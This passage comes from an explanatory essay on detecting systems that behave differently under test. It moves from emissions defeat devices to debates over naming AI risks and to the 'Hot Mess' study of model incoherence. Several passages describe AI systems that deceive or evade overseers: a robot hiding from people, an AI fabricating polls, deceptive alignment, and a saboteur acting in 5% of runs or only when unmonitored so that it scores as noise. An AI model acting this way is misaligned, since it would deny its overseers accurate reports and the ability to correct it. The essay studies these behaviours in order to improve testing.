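A test designer therefore needs to know whether a system can distinguish the test from real use, and whether its behaviour depends on the difference. The designer does not have to establish anyone's state of mind first. Thompson and his co-authors found the discrepancy in Volkswagen's cars without knowing about the 2006 meetings.

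Part of the law works the same way. American regulations define a "defeat device" by its effect. A device qualifies if it makes emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably be expected to meet, unless one of a few exceptions applies, such as protecting the engine from damage. In the early 1990s, General Motors used the air conditioning to signal when its Cadillacs were not being tested, because laboratories tested cars with it off. The company was trying to fix a stalling problem, but the change pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit, and General Motors paid an $11 million fine.

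Other penalties do depend on what people knew. EPA's *Notice of Violation* (2017), sent to Fiat Chrysler over different diesel vehicles, describes a separate offence of making, selling or installing a part that defeats emission controls. It applies only to someone who "knows or should know" what the part is for. Volkswagen admitted charges that included conspiracy, false statements and obstruction of justice. To support those charges, prosecutors needed evidence from emails, meetings and deleted files as well as the faulty cars, and individuals went to prison because of what they had known and hidden.

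After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments measured emissions from almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit that they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to an article from the University of Michigan. This caused much less outrage than Volkswagen's deception, partly because the manufacturers had not hidden their devices and claimed that legal exemptions covered them. The difference affected whom the public blamed, but it did not reduce the harm to people living beside the road. A regulator who had looked only for fraud would have missed most of the pollution.

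### Moving the test onto the road

Regulators responded by making tests harder to recognise. On September 25, 2015, a week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add to its tests driving cycles and conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use. CARB wrote to tell manufacturers that it would begin enhanced testing of diesel cars. Volkswagen's civil settlement required the company to test cars in use with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed it.

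The year before the Volkswagen scandal, ICCT (2014) noted in a study of diesel emissions that a European group was already working on adding on-road testing to the approval process for new cars. Regulators had known for some time that laboratory results were a poor guide to emissions on the road, and the scandal gave them a reason to act faster.

With the new tests, the EPA soon identified at least eight undisclosed pieces of emission-control software in about 104,000 Fiat Chrysler vehicles. It found most of this software through its own investigation. Some of the pieces appeared to make the vehicles behave differently in the official test, and the agency said that one or more might be defeat devices. It left open what the company had known, since it could object to the software without settling that question.

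Manufacturers could still cheat on a predictable road test, since software could match a standard route much as it matched a laboratory cycle. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* describes a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in emission controls by testing vehicles, without access to their code. Contag's team instead used a program to search the code of 926 versions of engine software, and found potential defeat devices in 406. "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore," said Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, in a UC San Diego news release.

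Searching code works well when the people who cheated wrote down a rule and the searchers know roughly what to look for. Volkswagen's curves matched published test cycles, so an expert who found them could see what they were for. An evolved program may contain no recognisable rule. Ofria's final remedy avoided the problem by measuring the organisms where they lived, much as portable equipment measures the exhaust of a car in traffic. This is the most direct answer to a system that recognises tests, but it is suitable only when the first failures are tolerable. Ofria could delete an organism that became too fast, and a regulator can recall a car after it has polluted for a month. A hospital could not responsibly test a radiation machine this way, because the first failures could burn patients.

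### Does deception require an intention?

People readily say that Volkswagen deceived its regulators. Whether Ofria's organisms deceived him depends on the definition of deception. In philosophy, deceiving someone traditionally means intentionally causing them to believe something that one knows or thinks is false. Volkswagen's supervisors did this. The organisms had no beliefs about Ofria and no intentions towards him, so under this definition they did not deceive him, although he was mistaken.

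Biologists who study animal signals often use a functional definition instead. A signal is deceptive if it makes the receiver respond as though something false were true, and the sender benefits from that response. A harmless hoverfly with a wasp's stripes deceives birds in this sense without intending anything. The organisms were deceptive in the same sense, because the test registered them as slow and they survived as a result. The Therac-25's display misled the operator but was not deceptive by this definition, because the machine gained nothing from the error.

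The best argument for requiring intention is that "deception" accuses someone of abusing another's trust and implies that they owe an explanation. It would be odd to demand an explanation from a hoverfly. A looser definition may also help people avoid blame, because a company could say that its software "deceived" the regulators without mentioning the engineers who wrote it.

On the other side, a definition that depends on intention is hard to apply to the systems that most need testing. Researchers could see that the test was failing without knowing whether the digital organisms intended anything. People who study AI agents that altered their own records can examine what was altered and who was misled before they agree on whether a machine can have intentions. Lawmakers also need a definition they can apply, since California's SB 53 attaches legal duties to deceptive behaviour by AI models.

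The functional definition serves testers better, as long as they do not treat meeting it as proof of guilt. It identifies cases where misleading the overseer helps the behaviour persist, and in those cases a repaired test may fail again. When Ofria changed his inputs, the organisms evolved a way around the change.

Knowing whether someone intended to defeat a test still helps testers predict what will happen next. Evolution has no foresight, so the organisms could adjust to a new test only after it had begun to remove some of them. Volkswagen's employees could prepare for questions before anyone asked them. In April 2014, soon after learning of the road measurements, they briefed a supervisor on the fines the company would face if regulators found the software. The company continued to hide it for another sixteen months.

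## Is "accident" the right name? From the 2016 definition to Google DeepMind's categories

People who plan for harms that have not happened yet have nothing to measure, so they start by sorting the possible harms into kinds. A regulator, by contrast, can measure a car's exhaust without first deciding whether anyone cheated. The names planners give these kinds of harm matter because each suggests a cause, a remedy and someone to blame. In AI, much of the argument over names has been about the word "accident".

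### The robot that hides

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poorly designed AI systems. It sorts them by where the design went wrong. The designer might write down the wrong objective, or might know the right one but find it impractical to check often. Even with the right objective, the system might learn badly from poor data.

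"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. If its designers reward it for an office free of messes, it might switch off its own vision so it finds none. It might also hide when people are around so they can't tell it about new messes.

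The definition depends only on what the designers wanted, and they wanted none of these outcomes, so all of them count as accidents, including both the mop and the hiding. Yet the hiding robot avoids its overseers because doing so serves its reward, which comes close to deliberate subversion. Amodei and his co-authors kept the label broad on purpose. They thought talk of superintelligent machines led to imprecise speculation and preferred to discuss practical problems with existing methods.

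"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also gives a looser description of an accident, in which the system produces "harmful and unexpected results". "Unexpected" is a stronger word than "unintended", because a company that foresees a danger and goes ahead anyway may cause harm that it expected but did not intend. Much of the later dispute is about whether to call that an accident.

In 2017, supporters of the label urged people worried about AI catastrophes to say "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk". They argued that "AI risk" made newcomers think of science fiction, while "accident" made it immediately clear that nobody had to be malicious. The new term also put a self-driving car's crash and the end of civilisation on a single scale, so sceptics could support work on small accidents without believing in the large ones.

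Critics replied that the word "accident" suggests a departure from a system's normal behaviour, whereas they feared systems whose normal behaviour would be destructive. One worried that a broad label might draw safety funding to work that engineers would do anyway, since much of robotics consists of stopping robots from bumping into things. Chemists had reportedly renamed their research "nanotechnology" when that field was attracting funding.

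### Causes further back

By 2019 people commonly divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both terms direct attention to the last step before the harm. "Misuse" suggests solutions that change a malicious person's motives or access, such as reviewing AI research before publication. "Accident" suggests better engineering, and people who used that term had emphasised making systems more robust and easier to interpret.

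Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system, but a better one would not have helped. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that safety also depends on regulation and legal liability, which change engineers' incentives.

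Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this a structural perspective, and applied it even to technology that works as intended. For example, some historians think that Europe's railways contributed to the First World War because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely. The railways were neither malfunctioning nor misused. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers in AI policy, and governments to develop shared norms and institutions. Their division of risks into accident, misuse and structural soon reached legal writing, in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022).

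A single outcome sometimes fits several names. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) asked whose values an outcome reflects. In her definitions, misuse means the people involved wanted the bad outcome, and misalignment means the AI wanted it but its creators did not. An accident happens through error, against the wishes of those in power.

She then imagined Bob, who can save his struggling business by buying an AI that plans its strategy. He buys it even though he suspects that, if everyone does the same, such systems will control everything within a few hundred years. Eventually the systems spend all the resources in the universe on keeping twenty-first-century businesses thriving. The outcome could count as misalignment because it reflects the machines' values, as misuse because Bob chose it knowingly, or as an accident because the legislators who left the decision to him may have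 made an error.

Part of the puzzle comes from the definitions. Bob did not want a ruined future, so by Grace's wording he did not misuse anything. He accepted a bad side effect that he thought likely. Under the Model Penal Code, this would count as recklessness or knowledge, depending on how certain he was, but the labels for AI risk had no equivalent grades.

### Does "accident" excuse anyone?

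This gap was Krueger's main complaint in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He thinks most AI x-risk (existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival) is structural, like climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people would accept some chance of it for a large personal benefit. In his view, "misuse" wrongly suggests a villain, and "accident" excuses developers who should have known better.

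Steven Byrnes, replying to Krueger's post, did not see why the word "accident" would excuse anyone. If a driver closes his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and crashes into a store, people say he did it accidentally but still blame him. President Carter's commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant also assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu answered that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word because it suggests nobody was at fault.

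*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as harm that occurs even though developers have good intentions and follow "reasonable safety practices". That definition rules out negligence, so it supports Krueger's suspicion about how people hear the word. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a broader usage in system safety, where a hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident, and an accident is any undesired outcome, no matter whose fault it is.

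Rohin Shah thought Krueger's argument applied to "structural" rather than "accident". People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, but "structural" sounds to Shah as though no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but he worried that "accident" would lead people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

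A structural explanation can still be about a specific organisation. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) study the 737 MAX, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. They argue that organisations building AI face the same pressures to drift towards failure, however capable their systems become. This kind of argument gives a company's managers something to change, so it would be odd to read it as an excuse.

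Another commenter, Evan Murphy, suggested replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Rob Bensinger replied that researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the warning was about somebody else, and that discussing developers' psychology would distract from the properties of the AI. These are good reasons not to name a research field after a state of mind, though a court judging a particular disaster would still have to consider the developers' state of mind.

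Byrnes eventually agreed that accident and misuse are a poor pair of categories. Suppose two countries each order an AI to win a war, and the fighting between the AIs kills everyone. In his view, neither side misused its AI, and neither AI did something its designers never wanted. He still thought it useful to separate an AI that does what its designers specifically intended from one that does not. Krueger doubted even this distinction, because intentions are "incomplete specifications". The generals wanted to win, but it would be odd to say they intended extinction.

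Unlike Krueger, the post *Proposal* recommended describing unaligned AI as an accident risk, like heavy machinery. To make a factory safe, its owner needs risk management as well as good intentions or one expert's brilliant plan. The post added that the comparison would discourage people from attributing human morality or irrationality to a machine. A commenter objected that a powerful system choosing to destroy humanity "sounds like war".

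The comparison with machinery is a sound guide to what developers owe other people. It is a weaker guide to prevention, because an AI system might wait until safeguards are off before causing harm, which a factory press cannot do.

### Who gave the order?

Richard Ngo has argued that the difference between misuse and misalignment may matter little once the harm is under way. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a talk based on his research at OpenAI, he predicted that as AI systems become more independent, a person who wants to do harm will tell an AI to carry it out on its own. He expected events from then on to look much as they would if the AI had decided to do the same thing itself.

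Many defences overlap too. A company can monitor its AI with much of the same equipment it uses to monitor users for misuse. Detecting a "backdoor", a hidden trigger that an attacker plants to change a model's behaviour, resembles detecting a model that behaves well only until it sees an opportunity to misbehave. Ngo also compared jailbreaking, in which a user's message gets a model past its safeguards, with one AI sending another a message that leads it to do something bad.

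Ngo thought the power of the people or machines involved mattered more. Publishing AI models openly looks unwise if the danger is terrorists building biological weapons, but it might help the defenders if the danger is a state, which will have capable models anyway. He therefore proposed the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AIs that tries to seize power illegitimately, whoever is in charge of it.

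In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) give a reason to distinguish misalignment from misuse. They argue that many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what people ask is also more useful to someone with terrible aims. They think better methods could avoid this trade-off in principle. But if they are right about current methods, someone who funds "AI safety" without distinguishing the two risks could reduce the risk of misalignment while increasing the risk of misuse.

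The two arguments are compatible if they apply to different stages. Ngo's argument covers monitoring and containment, which have to work no matter who gave the order. The trade-off arises earlier, when developers train a system to follow some people's wishes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves recommend methods of controlling AI, along with robustness and good governance, to limit misuse.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

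Dafoe, Rohin Shah and two other people who had commented on Krueger's post helped write Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its approach to safety. Shah and colleagues dropped "accident" and divided most of what it had covered between "misalignment" and "mistakes". They wanted to group risks that call for similar precautions.

| Area | What happens | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the AI cause harm against the developer's intent | A hacker gets help attacking critical infrastructure | Restrict access to dangerous capabilities and protect the model from theft |
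| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | It gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Improve oversight and training; monitor the AI and limit its access |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | It overloads a power line that, unknown to it, needs maintenance | Make AI more capable, check its actions and deploy it in stages |
| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or AIs cause harm that changing any one of them would not have prevented | Humanity gradually loses control as AI takes over political and economic responsibilities | Develop new norms and institutions |

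Shah and his co-authors used these categories to set the scope of their research plan, which concentrates on misuse and misalignment. They left out mistakes because they expected ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from them unlikely. They also excluded structural risks, because addressing these often requires institutions that an AI developer cannot create.

Google DeepMind calls its risk areas neither exclusive nor exhaustive. Volkswagen's software, for example, did what its developer intended, so it was neither misuse nor misalignment under these definitions, which both require harm against the developer's intent. Uber's crash would not count as structural, because engineers could have prevented it by leaving the automatic braking on. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe had treated structure as a way of looking at any case, even one that also had a simple cause.

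### What does a system know?

The boundary between misalignment and mistakes depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues define very broadly. A system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic* reasons that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. The system need not be able to put the factor into words; it is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads information from a model's internal activity, to detect it.

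*Extrinsic* reasons lie in the surroundings. Suppose an AI makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral. The harm depends on a fact the AI did not have, so this is a mistake.

One of their examples shows why they included the training process. Developers train an AI to trade shares, rewarding it when it makes money and penalising it when they catch it trading on inside information. This in effect rewards fraud they don't detect. The AI might come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate, perhaps by forgetting the fraud. If it had to be aware of the fraud to count as knowing about it, training could produce a system that commits fraud without counting as misaligned.

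The drawback of closing this loophole is that quite ordinary failures count as misalignment. The examples include systems that reject too many loan applications from minority groups, and assistants that praise an argument because the user likes it. Shah and his co-authors trace misalignment to two sources, flawed specifications and goals that generalise wrongly. The agent that flipped the Lego block and the agent that ran past the coin would therefore count as misaligned if they did any harm, although neither had any notion of what its designers wanted.

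This is hard to reconcile with their description of the AI as "an adversary" in cases of misalignment. A biased loan program is not an adversary, and it would not treat applicants more fairly when an auditor was watching.

The test is also hard to apply from outside. Shah and colleagues give a real example of a mistake, in which an AI system took a sarcastic post seriously and advised people to put glue on pizza to hold the cheese. Unlike the funeral, the joke was in the text, and the system apparently lacked the skill to see it. But if a probe found that the model had registered the sarcasm internally, the same advice would be misalignment. A user can't tell which it was from the recipe, though researchers can investigate, at least in principle.

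So the scheme still draws a line, but now between flaws that someone could find by examining the system and harms that depend on something the system did not know. Deliberate subversion is a subset of misalignment that Shah and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*. The system pursues a long-term goal that differs from what people want, knows that it differs, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. They worry about this more than any other risk they describe.

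They have a practical reason for the larger category. If overseers knew everything a system knew and judged its outputs correctly, they could catch both the biased loan program and the deceiver. That knowledge would not help with a new chemical whose destructive properties the system had failed to foresee. But learning what a system knows is a different task when the system is trying to hide it. In one of their scenarios, an AI plans a city, fabricates polls in favour of its plan and conceals the complaints. Its overseers would need independent records of what residents thought, while auditors of a loan program could begin with the program's own decisions.

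*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates safety, which concerns unintended behaviour, from security, which concerns attacks by malicious actors. A scheming model also blurs this distinction, because it acts like an attacker although nobody attacked it and its makers did not intend its behaviour.

### Names in use in 2026

There is still no standard vocabulary. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places loss of control under malfunctions, beside fabricated information and flawed code. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it, and the definition does not mention the systems' aims. "Malfunction" is a strange word for a machine that skilfully evades its overseers, but the category serves much the same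 purpose as "accident" did in 2016.

Companies also use "misalignment" differently, so two that promise to prevent it could have different work in mind. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, quotes a Google document on systems that act "adversarially against humans". IBM's list of misaligned actions includes using an agent for purposes its makers didn't intend, which others might call misuse.

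Coders for the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks described in other documents, avoid choosing one name. They record whether a human or an AI causes each risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the harm comes before or after deployment. In *The AI risk repository* (2024), intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35% of the total, and the remaining 30% fitted neither code. Harm that an AI causes unintentionally after deployment accounted for 14% of the entries, and harm that it causes intentionally for 5%. These are shares of what people had written about, so they don't measure how likely each kind of harm is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that the database's managers now sort real incidents by the same questions. For these incidents, a coder has to judge intent from an account of what happened.

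Experts who use the repository's categories still disagree about what they mean. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the repository's 24 kinds of risk over three rounds and let them read one another's reasons. One category, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", covers reward hacking and misgeneralisation as well as deception and the pursuit of power.

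One expert objected that harm occurs because of human values imprinted on a model, "not because AI has its own goals". Another called this an inflexibly anthropomorphic view of agency. This second expert said that a coding agent is pursuing a goal when it deletes a table from a company's live database as a step in a larger job, even if it did not acquire the goal as a person would. This functional sense of "goal" has the advantage that people can apply it without settling what a machine is.

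On average, the experts who rated misalignment gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took new precautions, and 9% with pragmatic ones. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or losses of $100 billion. These averages are hard to interpret because the experts understood the category differently. "Dangerous capabilities", such as skill at cyberattacks or deception, had the highest estimated chance of causing a catastrophe, at 21.5%. That category deliberately covers harm through misuse, misalignment or simple failure, so the experts could estimate the risk without knowing whose intention, if any, would be behind a disaster.

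The name also made little difference to whom the experts held responsible. They rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly responsible for preventing nearly all the risks, and governments and regulators as highly responsible for preventing most of them. This is mild evidence against Krueger's fear that a label will lead people to excuse developers. The evidence would be stronger if Saeri and his colleagues had described the same risk to different experts under different names.

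### Judging a system by what happened

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that people cannot infer misalignment from a bad result, however they define it. An aligned system may cause harm through bad luck or outside events, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. If every harm counts as evidence of misalignment, then misalignment becomes an explanation for every failure that nobody can test.

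Großmann gives the example of an AI that invents the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, in the year 2000. It does what its users ask, and nobody can foresee the consequences. If Transformers later do severe damage to society, someone judging by results would have to call the AI that invented them misaligned. In negligence cases, courts try to avoid this kind of hindsight by considering what a person could have known at the time. Großmann similarly wants people to set the target in advance, because after a disaster almost anyone can say that they never intended it.

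*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) shows how hard this is even when the target is fixed in advance. Its researchers collected the traits that workers wanted from AI in particular tasks. They then used a language model to read reports of 482 cases in which AI had performed such tasks, and asked whether the AI had shown the opposite trait and whether the incident would have happened without it. The workers' preferences came first, as Großmann would want, but the evidence of a trait came from incident reports, and almost any failure can be redescribed as a trait. A system that invents a fact through lack of skill might look "too imaginative", and its reliability failure would then be counted as misalignment.

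Großmann reports that OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, count unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment whether or not it hurts anyone. Shah and colleagues require both harm and a reason for it within the system or its training. But their test depends on whether the designers would endorse that reason, and designers who answer after a disaster have a strong incentive to say no.

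## The "hot mess" study: how much of a model's error is systematic

One bad result is weak evidence of what a system was aiming at. Researchers can learn more by running the system on the same task many times and checking whether it fails in the same way each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this consistency. They did the work in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic and presented it at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They asked whether very capable AI will fail by steadily pursuing goals that nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

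Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, had argued in a 2023 essay that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. His evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey measured people's impressions, so the new study was designed to measure the behaviour of AI models directly.

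### Splitting an error in two

Suppose that the right answer to a question is 10 and a model answers it four times. Here are three ways it could go wrong:

| Answers | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared gap between the individual answers and their own average. Together they make up the whole error:

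error = bias² + variance.

This works because each miss is the sum of two gaps, one from the answer to the average and one from the average to the target. Squaring that sum produces a cross term as well, but the cross term averages out to zero, because the gaps on either side of an average cancel. Hägele and his co-authors then define

incoherence = variance / error.

The "hot mess" study scores a model on a set of questions by dividing the total variance by the total error. A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0, and one whose mistakes scatter evenly around the right answer scores 1.

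The model in the third row has half the error of the one in the first, but its incoherence is higher. Incoherence can rise while a model improves because it measures the mix of errors rather than their amount.

### Longer reasoning, harder questions, larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. These were frontier models in the summer of 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

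On the multiple-choice questions, the frontier models gave a probability for each option. The researchers therefore needed a version of bias and variance for probabilities, and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

error = D(right answer, average prediction) + average of D(average prediction, each prediction).

The first term corresponds to squared bias and the second to variance. For the programming tasks, the researchers recorded which of the software's automatic tests each attempt passed and compared the result with passing them all.

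Their clearest result is that incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on every task and for every frontier model. Difficulty could explain part of this, because models reason longer about harder questions and get more of them wrong. To allow for this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were substantially more incoherent.

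Larger reasoning budgets made the models more accurate and slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think a larger budget may give a model more room to detect and correct its mistakes, though the companies do not publish how their budgets work.

The results for model size were mixed. The researchers gave general-knowledge questions to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They grouped the questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models did better in every group. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, although this second trend was noisy. As models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions.

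Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. Each model then took 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended closer to the bottom, and bias shrank faster than variance as the models grew. The researchers take this to mean that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to follow a long course towards it.

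Averaging several answers also reduces variance but not bias. If a model's squared bias and variance are both 8, its incoherence is 50%. Averaging 32 independent answers cuts the variance to 8/32 = 0.25, and incoherence falls to 0.25/8.25, or about 3%. The experiment with o4-mini followed this pattern. Voting among separately written programs doesn't reduce bias either. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

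### Industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They argue that language models don't naturally pursue goals and have to be trained to do so. Small deviations also build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them.

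One might expect them to recommend more work on reliability. Instead, they conclude that research on reward hacking and misspecified goals has become relatively more important. Their reason is that bias has two sources:

bias = (what the model does − what its training rewarded) + (what its training rewarded − what people wanted).

A more capable model should have a smaller first gap and, eventually, less variance, but neither improvement closes the second gap. The agent that flipped the Lego block did what its designers rewarded, so a more skilful agent would only have flipped it more reliably.

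This argument is reasonable, but the experiments do little to test it. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and believe hardly any misspecification was present. The study therefore leaves out the kind of failure they most want others to investigate.

The comparison with accidents is also imprecise, because an accident can be entirely systematic. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) describes a programming error at OpenAI that reversed the sign of a model's reward. People had been giving sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the reversed reward trained the model to produce it whatever the prompt. The staff were asleep and found out after training had finished. Nobody intended this, but the model failed consistently in the same way.

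### A saboteur that scores 95%

RobertM (2026) published the most detailed objections in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, which complains that the study "basically assumes away" schemers that deceive their overseers. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted.

That is true of a schemer that acts every time, but one that wanted to avoid notice would act rarely. Suppose an agent sabotages 5% of its runs and does the rest correctly. Score a correct run as 0 and a sabotaged run as 1, so that the target is 0. Then:

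- The mean error is 0.05, so the squared bias is 0.05² = 0.0025.
- The variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.
- The mean squared error is 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05.
- The incoherence is 0.0475/0.05 = 95%.

The agent may have had a purpose every time it struck, but it scores as almost pure noise. The same calculation for any failure rate *p* gives a squared bias of p², a variance of p(1 − p) and an incoherence of 1 − p. On a single pass-or-fail task, incoherence therefore equals the success rate, and rare failures count mostly as noise whatever caused them. By contrast, a model that picks one of four options at random has an incoherence of only 50% under the Brier score, another measure that Hägele and colleagues used. Its average prediction is spread over all four options, and the large gap between that average and the right answer counts as bias.

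The score also depends on which runs the tester treats as the same task. If the Therac-25 at Tyler failed about once in 500 ordinary treatments, its incoherence was 99.8% across those treatments but zero across repetitions of the keystrokes Fritz Hager used to reproduce the fault. Similarly, an agent that sabotages its work only when unmonitored would look perfectly consistent only to a tester who thought to separate the monitored runs from the unmonitored ones. An agent that sabotages 5% of its runs also has a 21% chance (0.95^30) of sabotaging none of the runs in a 30-run test.

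David Johnston, who commented on RobertM's post, gave a better argument for the measure. If a system is very good at achieving goals but has the wrong one, it should usually know the best way to achieve it and have no reason to act at random. Its failures should be consistent, like those of the agent that always ran past the coin. Finding mostly scattered failures in a capable system would therefore be some evidence that it is not competently pursuing a wrong goal. Johnston put little weight on the actual results, and suggested that a fair summary would call them "extremely weak evidence" that more capable AI will be prone to confusion rather than scheming.

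Another commenter answered that acting at random is often the best strategy. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, because a predictable bluffer loses. A saboteur facing inspectors has the same reason to be unpredictable. Johnston's argument therefore works best for a system with nothing to hide, and an overseer can't assume that about a system suspected of scheming.

RobertM also questions whether a high share of variance is reassuring, since a model might have a tiny bias and a much larger variance and still be capable enough to overpower people. Sohl-Dickstein considers this a much better position, because any goal the model was not trained to pursue would vary between copies and over time, so the copies would be less likely to work together towards the same bad end. The size of this advantage depends on how capable the model is. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*,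 Sohl-Dickstein's earlier work treats an entity's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. On that formula, a system with ten times the capability and half the coherence of another would be five times as effective.

### Do exam mistakes reveal goals?

A wrong answer in a chemistry exam usually shows that the candidate doesn't know the chemistry. If a model gives the same wrong answer 30 times, it probably has a fixed misconception, and the study counts the error as bias. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misalignment, but a model can have a misconception without having a goal.

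RobertM made this point about the smallest models that copied the optimiser, which missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it. He distinguished this from being inclined to do something else. Sohl-Dickstein was unsure what the distinction meant, since a lack of ability can also make a model tend to behave in a certain way. He defended the experiment because trends in how error falls with model size have often carried over from toy systems to powerful ones, and he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments about superintelligence.

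The trends he has in mind are mostly about how large a model's errors are, and using them to predict what a powerful system will aim at requires a further inference. Fixing an error also depends on whether the model is unable or unwilling to answer correctly, because a model that withholds an answer it knows might hide the problem from whoever tries to fix it.

The safety questions bear more directly on a model's goals. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 one question about being disconnected, it switched between the two answers on almost every attempt. They picked this example because it was among the most variable. The switching suggests that the model had no settled answer, but a model's answers about being shut down may be a poor guide to how it would act. When the researchers removed the answer options, they no longer had a fixed target for calculating bias, so they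 could measure only how much the models' free replies varied.

In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) objects to using such results to decide how organisations should govern AI. She worries that a model could give consistent answers and pass its checks while drifting from the facts as the company updates it. She founded VeracIQ, which offers a method for detecting this drift, so she has a stake in the problem. The drift would count as bias if someone knew the right answers. But organisations often use a model because they don't have those answers, in which case they can't calculate the score.

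### What survives the criticism

The claim about model size has held up worst. RobertM points out that in most of the experiments larger models were equally or more coherent. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein counters that two of the three main comparisons show a clear link between greater intelligence and greater incoherence, but those two are the survey of people's impressions and the bowl. The third, the only one that tested language models on real questions, gave the mixed result. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that the relationship is complex and makes the narrower claim that greater intelligence does not consistently reduce incoherence, which the data support.

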